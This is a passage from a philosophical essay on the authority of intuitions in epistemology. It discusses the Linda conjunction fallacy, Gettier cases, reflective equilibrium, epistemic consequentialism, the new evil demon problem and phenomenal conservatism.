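The experiment with the die also gives some reason to doubt that the students merely misunderstood the word "probable", because its instructions did not use the word. The students may instead have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested for this kind of misreading by asking doctors to rank the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in her lung might have. They told the doctors that she could have several symptoms at once. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked an unlikely symptom together with a likely one, such as partial paralysis with shortness of breath, above the unlikely symptom alone. Afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had taken each symptom to be one of possibly several. Misreading may explain some of the answers about Linda, but it is unlikely to explain the doctors'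 answers.

### Why Linda's case differs from Smith's

Tversky and Kahneman call a judgement a fallacy only if most people who make it would accept, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real error and should have known better. Doctors' judgements met this condition. When the doctors discussed their answers in a group, they did not defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

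The Gettier intuition differs from the intuition about Linda. If someone explains the justified-true-belief theory to a reader and shows her that Smith meets its conditions, she doesn't withdraw her judgment that he lacks knowledge. She concludes that the theory is wrong, as most epistemologists did after 1963. The conjunction rule follows from something she already believes, that a group cannot have more members than a larger group that includes it, and she can confirm it by counting. The justified-true-belief theory has no such proof. There is also a good explanation of why Linda would seem more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller even though she isn't, but nobody has an equally well-supported explanation of why Smith would seem to lack knowledge if he had it.

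However, not everyone gives up the intuition about Linda after hearing the argument against it. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students the correct argument alongside the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, and 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing. One student admitted that the conjunction rule was valid but added, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." So the rule's authority does not come from majority agreement, though it is less clear where it does come from, if not from the judgement of people who have thought about it.

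### Goodman's circle and Carnap's replacements

Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* in the 1950s that an inference is justified if it follows valid rules, and that the rules are justified if they fit the inferences people actually make and accept. He admitted that this looks circular but thought the circle harmless. On his view, we change a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. We go back and forth until the rules and inferences agree, and he held that this agreement is the only justification either needs. John Rawls, who used a version of the method in ethics, called the result reflective equilibrium.

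Both famous cases fit Goodman's description. People rejected the inference about Linda because it broke a rule they refused to change, and they rejected the definition of knowledge because it conflicted with a verdict about Smith that they refused to give up. But he offers no way to decide whether to give up the rule or the judgment when someone is equally attached to both.

Rudolf Carnap treated everyday judgements differently, using a method he called explication. The aim is to replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves its purpose better, as scientists replaced "warm" with "temperature". Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful in stating general laws, and as simple as the other requirements allow. Despite the similarity requirement, the new concept may depart from many everyday judgements if it meets the other three well enough. Goodman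 allows such departures only if the people who make the judgements agree to them.

The difference affects what we should say about the 85%. If the mathematical concept of probability replaced an everyday one, the students may have been applying the everyday one correctly, perhaps as a measure of how believable a story is. But students who chose between sequences only to win $25 made the same kind of mistake, which counts against this explanation. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, notes that there is no sharp line between analysing a concept, tidying it up and inventing a new one. He reads Goodman as doing some conservative tidying of our ordinary concept of justification.

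### Cohen: experiments cannot show that people are irrational

According to Rysiew, the experiments on reasoning set off a debate that some people call the Rationality Wars. One side thinks the results may show that people are quite irrational, and the other thinks we should revise our view of what rationality involves. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended ordinary people in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), remarking that the students who do badly in psychologists' experiments belong to the same population that goes on to run the institutions of modern civilisation.

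Cohen's main argument, which Stich (1985) sets out in detail in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, uses something like Goodman's method. To find out how people ought to reason, Cohen says, we have to start from intuitions, which are immediate and untutored inclinations to judge that a particular inference is right or wrong. We then look for the simplest set of principles that fits most of them, tolerating scattered exceptions as physicists tolerate small departures from the ideal gas laws. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence in reasoning, the underlying ability that produces these intuitions, has to start from the same intuitions and simplify them in the same way, so she will arrive at the same principles. Cohen concludes that people's competence cannot fall short of the norms, because the norms describe that competence.

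Cohen accepted that people reason badly, and he compared their errors to slips of the tongue. A tired speaker may say something ungrammatical, but this doesn't show that he has the wrong grammar, because his linguistic competence determines the grammar of his dialect. Similarly, inattention or a poor memory can spoil someone's reasoning without showing that his competence is defective.

The heart attack results fit Cohen's view, since most people answered correctly once the question was put in terms of a hundred men. Tversky and Kahneman, who are less hopeful, quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out", and reply that incoherence probably goes deeper. The 65% who preferred the bad argument about Linda had both arguments in front of them, so their choice is hard to explain as a slip.

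### Stich and Nisbett: the gambler's fallacy

Cohen's argument works only if people would, on reflection, endorse good rules. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, had already attacked this assumption in Goodman. A gambler who has been losing at roulette may stick to his number because he believes, wrongly if the game is fair, that it becomes more likely to come up each time it fails to. Many people reason this way, and some defend the principle even when they state it in general terms. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, wrote in a logic textbook that if a face of a die has failed to appear in very many throws, its chances grow "stronger and stronger". For people like Coppée, the gambler's rule and the gambler's inferences agree, so both are justified on Goodman's account.

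Another of their examples concerns judging whether a treatment works. Psychologists gave people figures like these:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 |

The recovery rate was 87.5% among both treated and untreated patients, yet many people conclude that the treatment helps because most of those who had it recovered. People who make this mistake are also willing to endorse the rule behind it, that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely.

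A defender of Goodman can reply that these people have not reflected enough, and that a good teacher could change their minds. Stich and Nisbett agree that this often works. They ask the gambler whether past throws have any causal influence on future ones, and when he says no, he usually sees the problem. But they could also make people who rejected the fallacy begin to doubt themselves, by arguing that if a fair coin gives roughly equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, a run of heads must be followed by extra tails to restore the balance. They stopped before converting anyone, for "obvious moral reasons". They conclude that reflection may lead the same person to different rules, depending on who is guiding it.

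This is the weakest part of their case, because they tried it on only a few people and did not complete the attempt. A gambler they had talked into the fallacy might have been talked out of it again if someone had pointed out the mistake in the argument about the coin. (The proportion of heads approaches one half because later throws swamp the early run, and no extra tails are needed.) Their more direct evidence, that people endorse the bad rules when asked, was also thin by their own account.

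The other possible defence is to insist that the gambler is justified by his own standards. Stich and Nisbett call this bizarre and say that almost all philosophers share their judgement. So they reject Goodman's account of justification by relying on an intuition about a case, much as Gettier did with knowledge.

They first suggest replacing the gambler's own reflection with that of the experts in his society, which would explain why the gambler is not justified. But it also implies that someone who says the experts are wrong about a rule is contradicting himself, and he plainly isn't. They finally propose that to call a rule justified is to say that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. They accept that some disputes about justification will then have no rational resolution.

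### Stich's possible reasoners

Stich replied to Cohen in 1985. Cohen took the comparison with grammar to show that competence cannot be defective, but French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences. Cohen's argument does not show that everyone has the same competence in reasoning, and his brief suggestion that this competence may be innate is not evidence. If competences differ, Cohen's method yields several sets of norms. He could say that each person's norms are right for that person, or that the majority's are right for everyone, but on either view a plainly irrational way of reasoning could turn out to be correct.

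In 1988 Stich gave a version of the objection that does not depend on any experiment. Even if every actual gambler would abandon the fallacy after enough reflection, a possible person could still reflect as long as he likes and keep it. If being justified were simply being in reflective equilibrium, he would be justified, but it seems that he would not be. One possible case is enough, as it is with Gettier's Smith. Widening the equilibrium to include a person's philosophical and psychological beliefs does not help, since someone's outlandish philosophy might support his outlandish rule. Restricting it to experts does not help either, since they might all fall under the influence of "ideology, recreational chemistry, or evil demons".

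This is a strong objection to defining justification as reflective equilibrium, which is what Stich takes Goodman to be doing. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that reflective equilibrium is good evidence that a rule is justified, because evidence can mislead, and the possible gambler would be someone it misleads. But if equilibrium is only evidence of justification, we still need an explanation of what justification is.

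Stich also concludes, more radically, that people in different cultures may have different concepts for evaluating beliefs, as well as different ways of reasoning. He cites research by Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo, who say that the Yoruba of West Africa distinguish beliefs for which a person has eyewitness evidence from all others, but do not distinguish knowledge from mere true belief. (Socrates's remark that the jurors did not see the crime would make good sense to them.) Stich asks why anyone should care whether a belief counts as justified by the concept that happened to come with his language. According to a review of Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nisbett's later studies of East Asian and Western habits of thought persuaded Stich that such diversity was real and not just possible.

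His question has an obvious answer if justified beliefs tend to be true, because most people want true beliefs. Stich accepts this but says that we would then value justification only as a means to truth. We might as well ask directly which ways of forming beliefs bring us truth, and drop the word "justified". Intuitions about justification would then play no role. However, one intuition seems to count against judging beliefs in this way, and it has proved much harder to dislodge than the one about Linda.

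### The atheist who needs a grant

A scientist has thought carefully about whether God exists and concluded that he does not. Her only chance of funding is a religious organisation that gives grants only to believers, and she is such a bad liar that she can convince its review board only by really believing. The grant would fund research that would give her many new true beliefs and correct many false ones about important matters. Would it be rational for her to believe in God?

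The case goes back to Roderick Firth in 1978, and this version comes from Berker's *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (2013). Although believing in God may well be useful to the scientist, Berker expects most people to agree that the belief would not be reasonable or justified in the sense that concerns epistemologists, because the prospect of a grant is no evidence that God exists.

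Berker is arguing against epistemic consequentialism, the view that what we should believe depends on what promotes good results of a particular kind, usually having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. In its simplest form, a belief is justified if it is part of the outcome with the best balance of truth over falsehood. If the scientist believes in God, then as she sees it she gains one false belief and a great many true ones, so the simple theory implies that she should believe. Berker compares this with the objection that utilitarianism permits sacrificing one person to benefit others. Rawls complained that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons, and Berker thinks that consequentialists about belief likewise ignore the distinction between propositions. On his view, gaining true beliefs about physics does not justify a belief about God.

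One could suspect that the money, the religion and the self-deception are what make this belief seem irrational. In 2013 Hilary Greaves gave an example that has none of them. Emily can plainly see a child in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out to play. If she is certain that there is one, each has only an even chance of coming out. A common measure of inaccuracy takes the difference between a person's confidence in a claim and its truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and squares it. If Emily believes her eyes, she makes no error about the child in front of her, but the best she can do about the others is to be 50% confident that each will come out. Her total inaccuracy is:

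0 + 10 × 0.5² = 2.5

If she denies what she sees, she is wrong about one child but can be certain, and right, about the other ten:

1² + 10 × 0² = 1

If Emily denies that there is a child in front of her, her beliefs become more accurate overall, yet the denial seems plainly irrational. Her case is a better test than the grant case because she has nothing to gain except accuracy.

### How consequentialists reply

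According to *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology*, reliabilism may be the most obvious theory of this kind, since it treats true belief as the basic goal. But a reliabilist need not approve of the scientist, because believing whatever will bring in a grant is not a reliable way of forming beliefs, even if the grant later leads to discoveries. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn, in *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2014), argue that reliabilism survives Berker's arguments "unscathed".

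This deals with the cases of the grant and Emily, but the same kind of trade-off can happen within a single process. In another of Berker's examples, a man believes of every whole number he considers that it is not prime. Fewer than 8% of the first million whole numbers are prime, so he is usually right. His belief that 17 is not prime therefore comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, yet the belief seems to have nothing in its favor. A reliabilist can answer that the man's process is something narrower, such as ignoring the number in front of him, but then has to explain why that is the relevant description.

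Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism*, instead accepts that the theory allows such trades. He argues that the comparison with ethics doesn't support an absolute ban on them. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong to give one person a mild headache to save five billion lives, and even Rawls lets some people's interests count against others' when he says that inequalities must benefit the worst off. It is unclear why the separateness of propositions should rule out all trades if the separateness of persons doesn't.

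Sharadin is right that the comparison by itself cannot establish a ban. But the verdict on Emily did not come from the comparison, and it does not seem to weaken as the numbers grow. If there were a thousand children in the summerhouse, denying what she sees would be more useful, but it would not be more reasonable. In ethics, by contrast, many people who would not kill one person to save five become less sure when the number is five million.

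Other defenders say that a theory can explain justification in terms of truth without holding that we should bring about as many true beliefs as possible. A belief could be justified because it is a proper response to evidence that it is true, whatever other beliefs it leads to. This removes the conflict with Firth's intuition, but it gives up the idea that made the view look like consequentialism.

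A determined consequentialist could still treat Firth's intuition as Tversky and Kahneman treated the one about Linda. In ordinary life, believing things without evidence mostly leads to false beliefs, so we may have learned to condemn it even in the rare case where it would make our beliefs more accurate overall. That would explain the intuition, but Tversky and Kahneman could also prove that the common answer about Linda was wrong. Nobody has proved that Emily should deny what she sees, although a theory implies it, and people who understand the calculation do not usually feel that their intuition was mistaken.

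## The deceived thinker: how internalists explain the authority of intuitions

Emily's beliefs would have become more accurate overall if she had denied what she saw, yet it seemed irrational for her to do so. In another well-known case, we are wrong about nearly everything around us and yet seem rational. Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, asked us to imagine that a demon or a malevolent scientist is secretly making our perception, memory and inference unreliable, while our experiences and reasoning are exactly what they would be if nothing were wrong. A simple reliabilist has to conclude that the beliefs we form in these ways are unjustified. Lehrer and Cohen found this unacceptable because they thought we would be just as well justified as we would be without the demon.

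Descartes used a deceiving demon to ask whether anyone can know what the world is like. Lehrer and Cohen grant that the demon's victims lack this knowledge, and ask only whether their beliefs are justified. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, credits this problem to Stewart Cohen, who thought of it as a graduate student and developed it in *Justification and truth* (1984).

In Graham's version, Norma is walking in a park and forming true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat while a computer feeds them to her, and nothing around her is as it seems. The argument against reliabilism, as it appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, then runs:

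1. Vicki's beliefs are no less justified than Norma's.
2. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So, if Norma's beliefs are justified, a belief can be justified even though an unreliable process produced it.

The stories of Norman and Truetemp suggest that reliability is not enough for justification or knowledge. If the argument from the deceived thinker works, justification does not require reliability either.

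Internalists judge Vicki as they judge the woman with jammed bathroom scales, but here the verdict covers everything a person believes about her surroundings. They disagree about what has to be internal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, mentalists hold that only a person's mental states can justify her beliefs, while others require that she can become aware, by reflecting, of what justifies them. Both groups can say that Vicki and Norma are equally justified, because the two women have the same experiences and would notice the same things if they reflected. Cohen's own reason was that when we call a belief justified, we are evaluating the thinker. If her belief fits the evidence she has, we should not hold her responsible for facts she had no way of discovering.

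### How externalists answer

Some externalists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. Graham, borrowing a word from Ernest Sosa, calls this reply heroic. Its defenders think of justification as a good route to truth, and Vicki's beliefs have no chance of being true. They usually add that she is *rational*, and that internalists mistake her rationality for justification. *Reliability and Two Kinds of Epistemic Justification* similarly distinguishes the objective justification that interests externalists from the subjective justification that interests internalists, and concludes that Cohen's example does not refute externalism.

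Timothy Williamson, who holds that only beliefs that amount to knowledge are fully justified, explains the intuition with the legal distinction between justifications and excuses. A driver who unknowingly speeds because his speedometer is faulty has an excuse, but he was not entitled to drive at that speed. Williamson thinks Vicki likewise has an excuse for her false beliefs, which internalists mistake for a justification. Madison argues in *On justifications and excuses* that this reply fails.

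One difficulty is that people can too easily be excused for their beliefs. Robert Audi pointed out, against a related proposal, that a man may be blameless for a belief because others brainwashed him into it, but Vicki seems to have more in favour of her beliefs than he does. Williamson can answer that Vicki, unlike the brainwashed man, believes what someone with good habits of thought would believe in her place. This distinguishes the two, but it also credits Vicki with something better than an excuse, and internalists can say that this is what they have always meant by justification.

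In 1988 Goldman tried to allow for the intuition by calling Norma's beliefs strongly justified, because a reliable process produced them, and Vicki's weakly justified, because she is blameless even though her process is unreliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, BonJour objected that this does not capture the intuition, which is that Vicki is at least as justified as Norma.

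Other reliabilists have changed where a process has to be reliable. In 1986 Goldman proposed that it must be reliable in "normal" worlds, meaning possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Vision is reliable there, so Vicki's beliefs are justified. But aliens could live in a world full of clairvoyance waves, which they use to detect things as we use light. Their clairvoyant beliefs seem justified, although clairvoyance is not reliable in normal worlds. Goldman gave up the proposal. Sosa's version instead requires the process to be reliable in the world of whoever is judging whether the belief is justified.

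| Where the process must be reliable | Vicki's beliefs | The aliens' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| In the thinker's own world | Not justified | Justified |
| In normal worlds | Justified | Not justified |
| In the actual world | Justified | Not justified |
| In the world of the person judging | Justified, when we judge her | Justified when they judge themselves, but not when we judge them |

Graham finds it hard to believe that the aliens speak truly when they call their beliefs justified but we speak falsely when we agree. Sosa's proposal has an equally odd result. If Vicki called her own beliefs justified, she would be wrong, because vision is unreliable in her world. These versions give the right verdict on Vicki only by considering how reliable her eyesight would be elsewhere, and it is unclear why that should make *her* beliefs reasonable.

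### Susan's dog and unicorn

Huemer (2006), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition*, compares two beliefs in one mind. Susan is a brain in a vat, and her senses always mislead her. She is also clairvoyant, and her clairvoyance is highly reliable. The two seem equally reliable to her, and she has no reason to doubt either. One day she seems to see a dog in front of her, and she also has a clairvoyant experience of a purple unicorn grazing in a field. There is no dog, but there is a unicorn. (To Susan, purple unicorns seem no sillier than dogs.) Huemer's argument goes like this:

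1. If reliabilism is true, Susan is justified in believing in the unicorn but not in the dog.
2. Someone who is justified in believing one thing and not another may rationally believe the one and withhold belief in the other.
3. A rational person in Susan's position could notice how things seem to her and what she believes, and report it correctly.
4. So Susan could rationally report that the dog and the unicorn seem alike to her in every way that matters, that she has no reason to trust one experience more than the other, and that she believes only in the unicorn.

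Huemer calls this report the Absurd Speech, because Susan has to admit that she accepts one experience and not the other "for no apparent reason". Even thinking this to herself would be irrational. He concludes that reliabilism is false.

A reliabilist might say that the reliability of Susan's clairvoyance *is* a reason to trust it, though she cannot recognise it as one. Susan would then be mistaken when she says she has no reason. Huemer changes the speech so that she says only that she does not *seem* to have a reason. The whole speech is then true, but it is just as absurd.

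A better reply is that reflecting in this way would give Susan a defeater. If she doubts that the dog is real, and the unicorn seems no more real than the dog, she ought to doubt the unicorn too. A reliabilist who allows for defeaters can therefore deny that her speech is rational. But the reliabilist must then accept the internalists' point that what Susan ought to believe depends partly on how the two experiences compare from her point of view.

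Huemer takes the example to show the idea behind internalism, which is that if everything relevant seems the same to a person in two cases, she cannot be required to believe in one and suspend judgement in the other. The relevant things include how clear an appearance is, how well it fits with other appearances and whether it seems reliable, but not whether it is an appearance of a dog or of a unicorn.

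Huemer argues that this also counts against some forms of internalism. Suppose Sam feels resentment on Monday and mistakes it for indignation. On Tuesday he really feels indignation, and he cannot tell the two feelings apart. His mental states differ, but it would be absurd for him to believe that he was indignant on Tuesday and suspend judgement about Monday. So he thinks justification depends on how things seem to a person, not on other facts about her mind.

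This also puts him at odds with BonJour, who thinks Norman's clairvoyant beliefs are unjustified. If Norman needs grounds for trusting clairvoyance but people don't need grounds for trusting their eyes, then Susan could rationally believe in the dog and not in the unicorn, and she could make the Absurd Speech the other way round. Huemer holds that clairvoyant beliefs based on appearances would be justified at first, but that what ordinary people know about psychics defeats most of that justification. So an internalist must give up either BonJour's verdict on Norman or the principle that Susan's case supports, unless seeing and clairvoyance differ in some way that is apparent from the inside.

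### From seemings to the authority of intuitions

If how things seem to a person determines what she is justified in believing, the simplest explanation is that seemings themselves justify beliefs. Huemer calls this view phenomenal conservatism. On this view, when a claim seems true to someone who has no defeater for it, the seeming alone gives her some justification for believing it.

Huemer also wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, where he counts several kinds of state as seemings. A squirrel seems to be outside the window, he seems to remember eating a tomatillo cake, and it seems to him that nothing completely blue is red at the same time. The last of these is an intuition, and so is the impression that Gettier's Smith lacks knowledge. On this view, a reader who has that impression has some justification for believing that Smith does not know, just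 as someone who seems to see a squirrel has some justification for believing that there is one.

The justification can be weak, and it can be lost in two ways. A rebutting defeater is evidence that what seems true is false, as when a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the appearance is a poor guide, such as learning that a red-looking object is under red lights. For the intuition that Smith lacks knowledge, a well-supported theory on which he does know would be a rebutting defeater. Evidence that readers deny him knowledge only because of what they have just read would be an undercutting one. Phenomenal conservatism thus gives intuitions authority without making them infallible, and it explains why experiments on them matter, since experiments can uncover defeaters.

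The reader does not first have to prove that her intuitions are reliable. BonJour objects that without a reason to think that appearances indicate the truth, a person who relies on them could be right only by accident. Lehrer and Cohen also require more: a person is justified in accepting something only if, given everything else she accepts, she is probably reliable about such matters. Vicki meets this condition, since she has every reason to trust her eyes. But Lehrer and Cohen admit that, on their theory, someone who sees an object and has no idea whether her eyesight is reliable lacks justification and knowledge. They add that people can evaluate their perceptions without noticing it.

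Huemer answers that the demand would lead to scepticism. If a fact justifies a belief only when we also have a reason to think that this kind of fact indicates the truth, then we need a further reason to trust that reason, and so on for ever. He avoids the regress by letting people rely on how things seem until they have grounds for doubt. This is a good reply to anyone who makes the demand of every source of justification. It is weaker against someone who makes it only of intuitions, on the ground that we can check our eyesight by touch but have no similar check on our verdicts about Smith.

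### Is it self-defeating to disagree?

Huemer also argues that nobody can justifiably reject phenomenal conservatism. Every belief that is a serious candidate for justification rests in the end on how things seem. Wishful thinking is not an exception, because a belief that someone holds only because he wants it to be true is not a serious candidate. A belief is justified only if what it rests on is a source of justification. So if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified, including the belief that they are not.

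Earl Conee objected that people justifiably accept the conclusions of arguments even if the conclusions themselves do not seem true. Huemer can grant this, since the premises still have to seem true. BonJour raises the more serious objection that a critic need only say that some seemings do not justify beliefs, not that none do. Peter Markie adds that a seeming might justify a belief only when some background condition holds, even though the belief does not rest on that condition.

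Littlejohn (2011), in *Defeating Phenomenal Conservatism*, explains how an externalist can use this gap. Audrey thinks that a gambler's word is worthless, but she believes something because Coop told her, not knowing that he is a gambler. She is wrong about why her belief is justified, but her position is not self-defeating. Likewise, an externalist can reject phenomenal conservatism because it *seems* false to him, and hold that this seeming justifies his belief because it is also reliable. He may be wrong about that, but his position is not self-defeating.

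The argument therefore works against anyone who gives seemings no weight at all, including wholesale sceptics about intuitions, but it does not show that every seeming counts.

### Insight and presentation

Several internalists agree that only some seemings count, and try to say which. BonJour, in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998), based knowledge that does not come from experience on rational insight. Someone who considers carefully whether a surface can be red and green all over at once seems to grasp *why* it cannot, from what it is to be red and to be green, rather than just finding herself convinced that it cannot. BonJour allowed that such insights can be mistaken, but held that an apparent insight is enough for justification.

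This standard is easy to apply to colours but hard to apply to Smith's case. Most readers are sure at once that Smith lacks knowledge, but epistemologists still disagree about why. If a reader must grasp the reason, few people have ever been justified in rejecting the justified-true-belief theory because of Smith's case.

Chudnoff's view has a similar problem. He thinks an intuition justifies a belief only if the person also seems to be aware of what makes the belief true. Bengson objects that people who have the familiar intuitions about Gettier cases, or about the wrongness of killing for fun, often have no idea what makes them true.

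Bengson's own requirement, that an intuition present its content as being the case, is easier to meet. He compares a woman who deliberately pictures a multicoloured balloon hovering in front of her with a woman who sees one. They may have the same image in mind, but only the second has an experience in which there *is* a balloon there, and only she has a reason to believe it. Similarly, one pupil may picture two triangles that agree in two sides and the angle between them and, at a teacher's suggestion, consider the idea that they are congruent, while another just sees that they must be. The claim strikes the two pupils differently, and on Bengson's view the clearer the presentation, the stronger the justification.

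Bengson also distinguishes presentations from seemings in general. A listener may feel drawn to agree with a charismatic speaker who says that nature demonstrates God's greatness, and may say that the claim seems true, but nothing has presented it to him as true. Huemer would probably deny that this listener has a seeming in Huemer's sense. So the disagreement is partly about words, though Bengson says more about what separates an intuition from a pull towards agreement.

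Bengson's account fits verdicts on stories better than BonJour's or Chudnoff's, because it strikes readers that Smith does not know even when they cannot say why. But anyone who, like Williamson, finds only an inclination to believe when considering Smith would lack this kind of justification, although he seems as entitled to his verdict as Bengson is to his.

### Intuition or understanding

Sosa takes an intuition to be an attraction to assent that rests only on understanding, so his account doesn't require a special kind of experience. He thinks this attraction can justify a belief if it comes from an ability to tell truth from falsehood by understanding alone. Boghossian (2016), in *Intuitions and the Understanding*, admits that this view is appealing. If the relevant facts are somehow contained in our concepts, it would be no mystery how people can discover them by thinking.

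Boghossian nonetheless rejects it for three reasons. An attraction to assent can itself be well or badly supported, so it cannot be the starting point that an intuition is supposed to be. Understanding also seems insufficient. A person can have the concept of red without that of green, or green without red, so neither concept contains the fact that nothing is both colours all over. Having both concepts is just having each of them, so he infers that some further insight is needed. And a person who thinks it permissible to push a man off a bridge to save five others may understand the question perfectly.

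The argument about colours is too quick. Someone can understand "three" without "five" and "five" without "three", yet it would be surprising if a person who understood both needed a special insight to see that three is less than five. The moral example is more convincing, but it extends to epistemic intuitions only if saying that Smith lacks knowledge is more like saying that an action is wrong than like saying that a bachelor is unmarried. Boghossian groups judgements about rationality with moral ones, and Emily's case supports him, because someone who thinks Emily should deny what she sees does not seem to misunderstand the word "rational".

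Boghossian also explains why one story overturned a theory of knowledge that most philosophers accepted. Phenomenal conservatism leaves this open, since a seeming might provide only a little justification. He thinks the story succeeded because it seems not merely true but *obvious* that Smith does not know. To find a claim obvious is to think that any competent, rational person would accept it without evidence, and so that it would take a great deal to defeat it.

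Boghossian does not think that reliability makes beliefs justified, but he accepts that evidence of unreliability would undermine them. Some philosophers argue that intuitions *could not* be reliable, because facts about logic or rationality do not cause anything in our heads. Boghossian replies that it would have helped our ancestors to think fairly accurately about what follows from what. This shows only that the reliability of intuitions could be explained, which is all he claims. The explanation is more plausible for intuitions about simple logic than for those about Smith's coins, although being able to tell who knows where the food is would also have been useful.

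### Seemings with bad sources

Phenomenal conservatism implies that a seeming provides some justification whatever its source, as long as the person has no reason to distrust it. In an example by Susanna Siegel, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry. Because of this belief, his face looks angry to her, though it would not look that way to anyone else, and she does not know that her belief has affected what she sees. On Huemer's view, the angry look of his face now gives her some justification for the belief that caused it to look angry.

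The same thing can happen with epistemic intuitions. Suppose a garage owner is convinced, without grounds, that women do not understand engines. A woman who works for him says that the fuel pump has failed, and it strikes him that she does not know this. He is not aware of any inference from his prejudice. If he has never had occasion to question it, phenomenal conservatism implies that his intuition gives him some justification for believing that she does not know.

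Defenders have several replies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Skene suggests that critics confuse an irrational person with an irrational belief, and Chris Tucker says that the person has justification but is blameworthy and lacks something else that knowledge requires. Huemer compares Jill to someone who hallucinates because of something he did earlier but doesn't realise that this is the cause. The hallucination can still give him a reason to believe what he seems to see.

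Huemer's comparison is imperfect, because taking a drug is not bad reasoning, whereas Jill is accused of turning a groundless belief into evidence for itself. Tucker's reply is better, but it concedes that justification in Huemer's sense is only part of what we want to know about a belief. It would be odd to tell the garage owner's employee that his low opinion of her knowledge is justified, even if we added that he is to blame for it.

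Critics also describe seemings with abnormal causes. In Markie's example, a brain malfunction makes it seem to a man looking at a walnut tree that somebody planted it on April 24, 1914. Huemer accepts that such a belief could have some justification, but points out that nearly everyone knows that people cannot tell such things by looking, and this knowledge is a defeater. He doubts that we can imagine the case vividly if the man lacks this knowledge, or that our intuitions about it are reliable, because they are probably responses to similar cases in ordinary life.

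That may be right, but the case of Susan, a disembodied clairvoyant who detects unicorns, is strange too. If strangeness makes intuitions unreliable, it also weakens the support her case is supposed to give phenomenal conservatism. Huemer can use less exotic examples, such as Sam and his feelings, but he cannot dismiss the walnut tree case as too strange and still rely heavily on Susan's.

### The terrorist's intuition

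Littlejohn raises a moral version of the problem. He imagines terrorists in an isolated culture. It strongly seems to them that everyone is God's property and that God demands the killing of innocent people, and they have never come across anything that casts doubt on this. Phenomenal conservatism then seems to imply that they are justified in believing they ought to kill. Littlejohn adds the principle that anyone who justifiably judges that she should do something is justified in doing it. Together, these claims imply that the terrorists act permissibly.

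Huemer believes in objective moral truths and does not accept this, so he has to deny the principle. Littlejohn argues that Huemer then loses his case against externalism. Suppose a woman says that two actions seem equally obligatory to her, that her beliefs about them are in perfect order, and that she will do only one of them, though she sees no reason to choose it over the other. Her speech is as absurd as Susan's. If Susan's speech shows that only what a thinker is aware of can affect whether her beliefs are justified, the woman's speech should show the same about her actions, and the terrorists are justified in killing. If the woman's speech does not show this about actions, it is unclear why Susan's should show it about beliefs.

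Littlejohn suspects that neither speech shows much. It is absurd to say "these two creatures belong to different species, but I have no reason to think so", yet nobody concludes from this that species depend on what we are aware of. The absurdity also disappears when we talk about somebody else. We can say that a gambler's belief that he will win the next hand is less justified than his well-supported belief about the colour of the next marble, although he cannot see any difference.

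Huemer has pointed out that his view gives the terrorists only *some* justification, and that beliefs with terrible consequences may need much more before anyone should act on them. This does not fully answer Littlejohn, who stipulates that the seemings are strong. A better reply is that Susan still looks irrational when we describe her from outside, because she trusts one experience and rejects another that seems to her exactly as good. The woman who does only one of two actions that she thinks equally obligatory also looks irrational. But Huemer must say that the terrorists' action can be rational from their point of view and still be unjustified, and an externalist can ask why the same is not true of a belief. This leads back to the heroic reply about Vicki, that internalists are right about rationality but wrong to identify it with justification.

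### When intuitions conflict

People can also have opposite seemings about the same story. It seems to many lay people that Katie knows there is a pen on her coffee table, but to many philosophers that she does not. Phenomenal conservatism implies that both groups have some justification, but not that both are right. The same would hold for two witnesses who remembered a car as being different colours.

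Learning that they disagree should give both the philosopher and the lay reader a reason to doubt their verdicts about Katie, just as Huemer mentions the existence of many conflicting religions as a reason to doubt a religious belief that merely seems true. The philosopher can no longer defend her verdict just by citing how the case strikes her, because the lay reader can do the same. She needs a reason to think that she is the better judge, and the evidence about philosophical expertise gives her only limited support.

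Disagreement causes particular trouble for Boghossian. If finding a verdict obvious means taking it to be one that any competent, rational person would accept, then learning that many competent people reject it counts directly against the verdict. Boghossian thinks that the experimental work on intuitions is flawed, but he does not discuss it in that paper. His account works well for the story of Paul and Mary Jones, about which people nearly everywhere agree, but it gives much less authority to the textbook verdicts on Katie and Darrel.

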